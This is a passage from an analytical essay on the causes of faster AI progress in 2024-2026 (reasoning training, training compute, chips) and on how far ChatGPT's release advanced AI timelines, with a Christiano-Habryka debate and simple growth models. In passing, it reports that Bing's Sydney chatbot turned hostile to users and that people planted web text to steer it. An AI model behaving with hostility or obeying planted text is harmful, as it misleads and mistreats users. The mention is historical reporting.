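These problems make the April date compatible with reasoning models as a cause, but reasoning models don't explain all of the faster progress. Models without reasoning training also improved quickly in 2024. The highest score among them rose from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 a year later, or about 11 points a year. The trend of 6 points a year is lower because it starts with GPT-4 and includes the slow year after it. So something other than reasoning models was already helping,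 possibly better data, or reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before anyone sold the result as a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 also had about ten times GPT-4's training compute.

Comparisons between models of the same period are better evidence for the effect of reasoning training than the timing of the speedup is. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before GPT-4.5. By Epoch's estimates, Claude took about a sixth as much training compute, yet it scored 4 points higher on the ECI with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek's R1 allows an even closer comparison, because DeepSeek built it from its own V3 model and released it less than a month later. The additional training raised total training compute by about 18% and the ECI score by 6.6 points, from 133.1 to 139.7. At 14 points a year, that is nearly six months of progress. R1 also uses more inference compute per answer, so the training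 can't account for the whole gain.

The two DeepSeek models differ less in time horizon (18 minutes for V3 and 27 minutes for R1, with widely overlapping intervals), so the benefit depended on the test.

### Tasks that are harder to check

If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the acceleration, models should have improved less on other tasks. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although progress on checkable tasks remained exponential.

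This fits the technique explanation, but it only shows where models are weak now. METR would need results on the same tasks for models from before 2024 to show that progress in judgement hasn't sped up.

Company data on real work have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The rise in success rates is rapid progress on work messier than a benchmark, but there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with.

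Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. So the acceleration on benchmarks may not carry over fully to ordinary research.

Differences within the checkable subjects are harder to interpret. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on a maths version of the ECI and 164 on a software version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version. Both subjects suit reinforcement learning, so the gap probably reflects what each company chose to train its model on. This suggests that training choices affect where a model improves, which is harder to explain if progress comes only from more compute.

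### Chips, money and the slow year

The attention explanation also roughly fits the date of the speedup. ChatGPT was released eighteen months before mid-2024, and a new cluster can easily take that long to fund, build and use for training. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the surge in new AI computing capacity in 2023 reached roughly 6x a year. If developers needed about a year to turn those chips into better models, progress should have sped up in 2024.

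This prediction is too loose to be a strong test, because almost any date from early 2024 to the end of 2025 would fit some plausible delay.

Training compute provides a better test. If the new chips improved models mainly by making training runs larger, the best models of 2024 and 2025 should have used far more training compute than GPT-4. Epoch's estimates show nothing of the kind:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
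|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, training compute grew about threefold in 2.4 years, or 1.6x a year. At the older rate of 4x to 5x a year, it would have grown 28- to 48-fold. The estimate for GPT-5 is uncertain, ranging from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but even the upper end implies growth of only about 2.6x a year. The largest runs, such as xAI's Grok 4, but not GPT-5, stayed on the older trend.

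Epoch estimated training compute for some models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores. Those estimates can't be used to test the relationship between compute and capability, because they assume it.

This is the best evidence against the simple version of the attention explanation, in which money pays for larger training runs, which produce better models. The money may still have helped by paying for experiments that led to better methods without making any released model larger.

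### New hardware for reinforcement learning

The two explanations can be combined. Perhaps reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was the method that mattered, but developers could use it on a large scale only because they had new chips. The method needs a lot of computation, and having more chips also lets a company sell the long answers that the trained model gives.

R1 shows that a developer didn't need much hardware to get started. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to turn V3 into R1, or 3% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 by August 2022. So the leading laboratories probably had enough hardware for a training run like R1's before ChatGPT came out. They presumably lacked the knowledge of how to do it and a base model good enough to solve some of the problems. They may also have needed many failed experiments first, which the estimate for R1 doesn't include.

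Later models support the combined account better. Epoch assumes that reinforcement learning took about 10% as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4. Even at the lower end, Grok 4's reinforcement learning would have taken more compute than all of GPT-4's training. Using that much compute would hardly have been practical without the clusters that companies built after 2022.

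So the new chips probably do more to explain why the faster pace continued through 2025 than why it began. The account is hard to test further because developers don't publish yearly figures for reinforcement learning compute. It also leaves open whether public enthusiasm led to the chip purchases, since developers might have bought many of the chips anyway for larger pre-training runs.

### Whether the faster pace is temporary

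If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, there is a good argument that the acceleration can't last. Once reinforcement learning takes up more than a small share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as training compute overall, and progress should slow towards its earlier rate. Some forecasters therefore expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

A temporary acceleration would still have a lasting effect. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every 7 months. After those two years, they would be about 11 times as long as on the slower trend, which would take another two years to reach the same length. Time horizons would remain about 11 times as long as on the slower trend even after the faster growth ended.

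The ECI shows no slowdown so far. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch's trend for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the expected range. If the record had risen by only 6 points a year since GPT-5.2 Pro set it at 155 in December 2025, it would have been about 161 by then.

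Epoch changed its scoring method between the two analyses, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. That is too little to hide a return to 6 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable's score is a single data point, so it is weak evidence of a further acceleration. It is stronger evidence that no slowdown had begun by early 2026, though one remains possible in 2027.

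Time horizons are less useful for this question. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But Lee quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks because too few are hard enough to show where such a model fails, so a modest slowdown or acceleration after that point would be hard to see. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still say these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

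Anthropic's internal scores point to a second acceleration beginning around October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on the company's own version of the ECI have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI assistance in research. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough may have started it, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't explain why it has lasted.

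Outsiders can't see this second acceleration clearly in Anthropic's released models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show one step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. The evidence for the faster trend depends on unreleased models. According to Infobae, METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more remarkable than it is.

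If METR is right, the forecast of a slowdown could still be correct about reinforcement learning. The returns from reinforcement learning may be shrinking while AI research assistance makes up the difference, so the overall trend would look the same. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

### Predictions and observations

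The table compares the predictions of the two explanations and the combined account with the evidence.

| | Attention paid for larger training runs | Better techniques | New chips made large-scale reinforcement learning possible | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Progress speeds up in 2024 or 2025, after new clusters open | Progress speeds up when reasoning models arrive in September 2024 | It starts with the first reasoning models and continues as clusters grow | Best fits in April 2024 (ECI) and October 2024 (time horizon), with a wide margin of error; other models also improved quickly in 2024 |
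| Domain | Gains on most kinds of task | Largest gains where a computer can check answers | Largest gains where a computer can check answers | Acceleration on three metrics that lean towards maths and programming, none on WeirdML V2, and little earlier data on judgement |
| Compute | Training compute of the best models grows faster than before | Capability speeds up without faster growth in training compute | Total computing capacity and reinforcement learning compute grow quickly, even if final training runs don't | Training compute grew about 1.6x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5; growth in new computing capacity peaked at roughly 6x a year in 2023; reinforcement learning compute is mostly unpublished |

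## How progress might have gone without the release of ChatGPT

Without the release of ChatGPT, AI would probably have improved a little more slowly. Estimates of the delay range from about a week to many months, and they depend mostly on how soon something else would have drawn the same attention.

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about this in early 2023. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, later leading the team that applied it to language models. Habryka heads a non-profit that runs online forums on AI safety. Christiano had published a defence of his RLHF research, arguing that the technique had so far mattered little to AI companies' revenue and had hardly sped up AI development. Habryka found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's release.

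### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka thought ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, he raised his figure by half.

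Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models. They hadn't noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, until they could try a model in a free chat window. Something else, probably GPT-4, would have corrected the mistake eventually. On this view, investors would have spent most of the $10 billion anyway, and the better question is how much spending the release brought forward, and by how long.

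He also objected that such estimates add up to too much. The invention of the Transformer, the founding of OpenAI, the release of GPT-3 and Google's decisions about its own models all affected AI investment, and if each is credited with a huge sum, the total exceeds the variation to be explained. But he then pointed out that when causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². An estimate of $10 billion for one event is therefore more plausible than it first seems.

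Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought investment varied by about 50% from year to year and that products caused half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment, he did not dispute the $10 billion, which was an increase of just 2 to 5%. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do all the intellectual work people do) by one or two weeks, and an increase in a single year by less than a week. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

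### From money to time

Neither of them showed a calculation, but a simple one gives similar numbers. Suppose investment grows at a yearly rate g, and an event raises it by a fraction x for good. Investment then reaches every later level earlier than it would have, by:

time gained = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) years

If investment doubles every year, a 2% increase gains about 1.5 weeks and a 5% increase gains nearly 4. If it grows only 30% a year, the same increases gain about 4 and 10 weeks. The gain is larger when growth is slow because investment takes longer to grow by the extra few per cent.

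The formula also shows where the two men disagreed. Habryka thought that the investment ChatGPT attracted went more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does, so he gave it three to five times the weight. That turns an increase of 2 to 5% into one of 6 to 25%, which gains 4 to 17 weeks if investment doubles yearly, a range that includes his estimate of 8 to 16 weeks. His figure was also high because he expected the extra investment to last and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the $10 billion suggests.

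The calculation treats the increase as permanent, although a rival product might have brought in the same money a few months later. It also ignores the delay between raising money and running chips, and the possibility of a shortage in which extra money mostly raises the price of chips. Some progress comes from research that doesn't depend on new investment, so capability would move forward by less than investment does. The release may also have had effects that have little to do with money. Habryka worried most about the number of companies that would now build advanced AI, and thought that regulation would be much harder with both Google and Microsoft fully committed. Another participant in the discussion instead expected a string of startling AI products to alarm the public and increase support for regulation.

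Some of the 2023 guesses held up well. Habryka estimated that start-ups and new organisations accounted for about $100 billion of AI investment, and Stanford HAI later counted $104 billion of private AI investment for that year. He estimated that large companies such as Google and Microsoft were investing another $100 billion to $400 billion. The four biggest spenders' capital spending for all purposes was about $156 billion, so total AI investment was probably near the bottom of his range and ChatGPT's share of it near the top of its range, at 4 or 5%.

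Other guesses about what came next were too cautious. One participant doubted that four big companies could each put $50 billion a year into AI, because at $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, each would need to hire about 55,000 people. By 2026 the four planned to spend an average of about $180 billion each, for all purposes. The mistake was in the equipment figure, since the companies bought far more hardware per employee than anyone in the discussion imagined.

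With capex growing about 70% a year, as it has since 2023, an increase of 2 to 5% amounts to a gain of two to five weeks. The estimate depends much more on which total is used for investment than on the growth rate. Private investment in generative AI was only $25 billion in 2023 and grew about 2.6x a year over the next two years. If $10 billion of the $25 billion came because of ChatGPT, investment was 66% higher than it would have been, and the formula gives a gain of about six months. That is surely too high for AI as a whole, because the $25 billion leaves out what Google and others spent from their own profits, but it may be closer for start-ups that depended on outside investors.

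### What would have replaced it

If ChatGPT had not been released, GPT-4 is the obvious candidate to have caused a similar reaction. OpenAI had already trained it when ChatGPT came out, and released it about 15 weeks later. If GPT-4 would have caused the same reaction, ChatGPT brought that reaction forward by at most about 15 weeks, however much investment followed.

Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might not have attracted as much public attention. Two days before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, a model of similar ability also trained with RLHF. Developers could use it through a programming interface, but it attracted far less attention. So a capable model was not enough, and if OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, the public might have taken much longer to notice. However, GPT-4 was a much better model, and investors and rival companies can find out what a model can do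 without a chat interface. Microsoft was in advanced talks about a further investment in OpenAI before ChatGPT came out.

Other companies could also have released a chatbot. Google had LaMDA and PaLM but was in no hurry to release either. It announced Bard in response to ChatGPT, so Bard doesn't show what Google would have done on its own. Anthropic had its own RLHF training and a working chatbot. Habryka refused to count Anthropic as independent evidence because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. That is a reason not to credit other people with inventing RLHF, but a chatbot from former OpenAI staff would have served the public just as well.

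Habryka noted that no other laboratory focused on capability had developed RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his point. Christiano thought someone would have developed it once it was worth money. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected he would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

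### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano believed that OpenAI could have had much the same success with supervised training on good dialogues, in which a model learns to imitate examples. He had seen comparisons of text-davinci-003 with text-davinci-002, an earlier version trained without RLHF, and the differences were real but modest. Another participant replied that average scores on ordinary tasks don't show how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it say something outrageous, which matters to a company that fears bad publicity.

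Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became hostile towards some users in February 2023. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that supervised training had produced an unsellable product, whereas RLHF had produced ChatGPT. Christiano thought Microsoft had just done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with far worse failures than ChatGPT.

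Sydney is weak evidence either way. Habryka's case depended on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney also read web pages while it answered, and some users planted text online to steer it, which nobody could do to ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT are better evidence that RLHF added something, since human raters clearly preferred its responses to those of models with supervised training alone. But these experiments can't show how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse chatbot.

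This dispute mattered to Christiano and Habryka because they were judging RLHF research, but it matters less for judging the effect of ChatGPT's release. If supervised training would have been good enough, other companies could have produced a substitute more easily, so the release made less difference. If RLHF was necessary, a substitute would have taken longer, but OpenAI would still have had the technique ready for GPT-4.

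### Davidson's wake-up

Christiano's argument implies that investors would eventually have noticed AI's value and that ChatGPT affected only when they did. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes a forecasting model that includes such a moment, which he calls "wake up". In the model, governments, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies realise that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the economy, and investment then grows as fast as the supply of chips and skilled people allows. Davidson expected this to happen by the time AI produced that much value, and probably much earlier, after impressive demonstrations.

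Davidson gives continuous growth rates, which he calls wild guesses, and the table converts them to yearly factors. The factor for training efficiency before the wake-up follows from his estimate that efficiency doubles 1.25 times each time cumulative research spending doubles.

| Quantity | Before the wake-up | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | not given as a single rate | 2.6x at first, later 1.25x |
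| Research spending on AI software | 1.22x | 1.28x |
| Training efficiency | 1.28x | 1.36x |
| Research spending on chips | 1.05x | 1.19x |

In this model, public attention speeds up AI progress mostly by making training runs larger. Companies can quickly devote a bigger share of the world's chips to one run, but better methods arrive only slightly faster. Davidson expected chip progress to take more than ten years to reach its new pace, because it depends on all the research done so far, and a few years of higher spending add little to that total.

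Events after ChatGPT look rather different from what Davidson assumed. Spending on the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4x a year since 2016, close to his rate for after the wake-up, and training compute stayed on its old trend. Efficiency has probably improved several-fold a year, much faster than he assumed for either period. Total spending does fit his assumptions, since the big companies' capital expenditure grew far faster after 2023 than before.

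It is also unclear whether ChatGPT was a wake-up in Davidson's sense. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects investment to grow once AI can readily automate a noticeable share of intellectual work, for instance more than 3%. He doubted that the AI of early 2023 could automate even 1%. He adds that more money might not speed up progress quickly, since new researchers can take years to reach the cutting edge.

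The idea of a wake-up still helps to put a number on Christiano's reply. Suppose that investment grows 30% a year before people notice AI and 70% a year afterwards, roughly as capex did before and after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought the change forward by D years, it brought every later level of investment forward by:

D × (1 − ln 1.3 / ln 1.7) ≈ 0.51 × D

Investment would still have grown during the delay, so the time gained is only about half the delay. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect 15 weeks later, the gain is between seven and eight weeks, twice Christiano's highest figure and just under Habryka's lowest. If nothing else would have had that effect for two years, the gain is about a year. Both estimates assume that attention caused the whole change in growth, so they probably overstate ChatGPT's effect. The length of the delay, D, is far more uncertain than the growth rates.

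### Gains borrowed from the future

Christiano expected a small effect partly because of what AI safety researchers call an overhang, a store of unused improvements. Methods and chips keep improving even while people underestimate AI. When people stop underestimating it, they start from lower spending but have more unused improvements to draw on, so progress is faster for a while. He thought this would cancel most of what anyone could gain by slowing AI down. The same argument implies that an early boom uses up progress that would otherwise have come later.

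The largest published training run in mid-2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson estimated that a developer with a tenth of the world's computing power for a year could have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. He expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030, because training runs were growing faster than the world's stock of chips. A wake-up in 2030 would therefore leave much less room for a sudden jump. He concludes that scaling up early is a sure way to prevent an extremely fast rise in capability later, but adds in a footnote that doing so might cause the wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by many years.

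Companies could only partly have made up for a late start. A company that starts late can rent a larger share of the existing chips, but the total supply is limited by the factories already built. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the time to build a chip factory at two to five years. If ChatGPT led Nvidia's suppliers to expand earlier, a world without it would have had fewer chips for years, however eager investors later became.

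Methods are easier to catch up on. DeepSeek's R1 showed that reasoning training takes little compute once developers know how to do it. If the boom in spending had come a year later, developers might still have discovered reasoning training at about the same time, and then made up some of the lost ground quickly. They might also have discovered it later, because they had fewer chips for experiments. The overhang argument is strong only if research continues at nearly its usual pace before investors take an interest.

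### If compute had grown more slowly

In the calculations so far, ChatGPT raises investment once, and investment then grows at the same rate as it would have without ChatGPT. If public attention instead raised the growth rate permanently, the gap between the two cases would widen every year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, and that efficiency progress follows Jones's model of research with experimental compute as the only input. If a company always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same way, then in the long run:

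growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same, and λ/β is the return to research. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ must be constant too, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

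To check this, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, because models in the same family share the same methods. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models whose training data didn't grow with their size. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. They don't consider the check decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens a little for the largest models.

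In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continued. At an 80% success rate, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and a 50% horizon of one week would come seven years late instead of two.

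If OpenAI's compute had grown 3x a year without ChatGPT instead of 4x (both figures are invented), its growth would have been 21% slower on a logarithmic scale. By the same reasoning as before, time horizons would then have doubled every 9 months or so instead of every 7. After three years, they would have been about seven and a half months behind, a longer delay than either Christiano or Habryka suggested, and the gap would have kept growing.

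Much of this result comes from assuming that better methods depend entirely on compute. If efficiency had grown 3x a year regardless of spending, the lag after three years would be only about four months. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. They still left out AI systems that do research, and methods that someone would have found without a bigger budget.

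Recent data fit the strict proportionality poorly. From mid-2024 to late 2025, time horizons doubled about every 4.3 months. If OpenAI's earlier compute growth of nearly 5x a year went with a doubling time of 7 months, the faster pace would have required growth of about 13x a year. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research spending rose only from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, enough to buy perhaps 2.3 times as much compute as the year before. A delay between buying compute and releasing models could explain part of the mismatch, and one company's spending over one year is limited evidence. Still, a gap this large suggests that something besides compute, most likely reasoning training, lengthened the time horizons. To the extent that it did, having less money for chips would have slowed progress less than the model implies.
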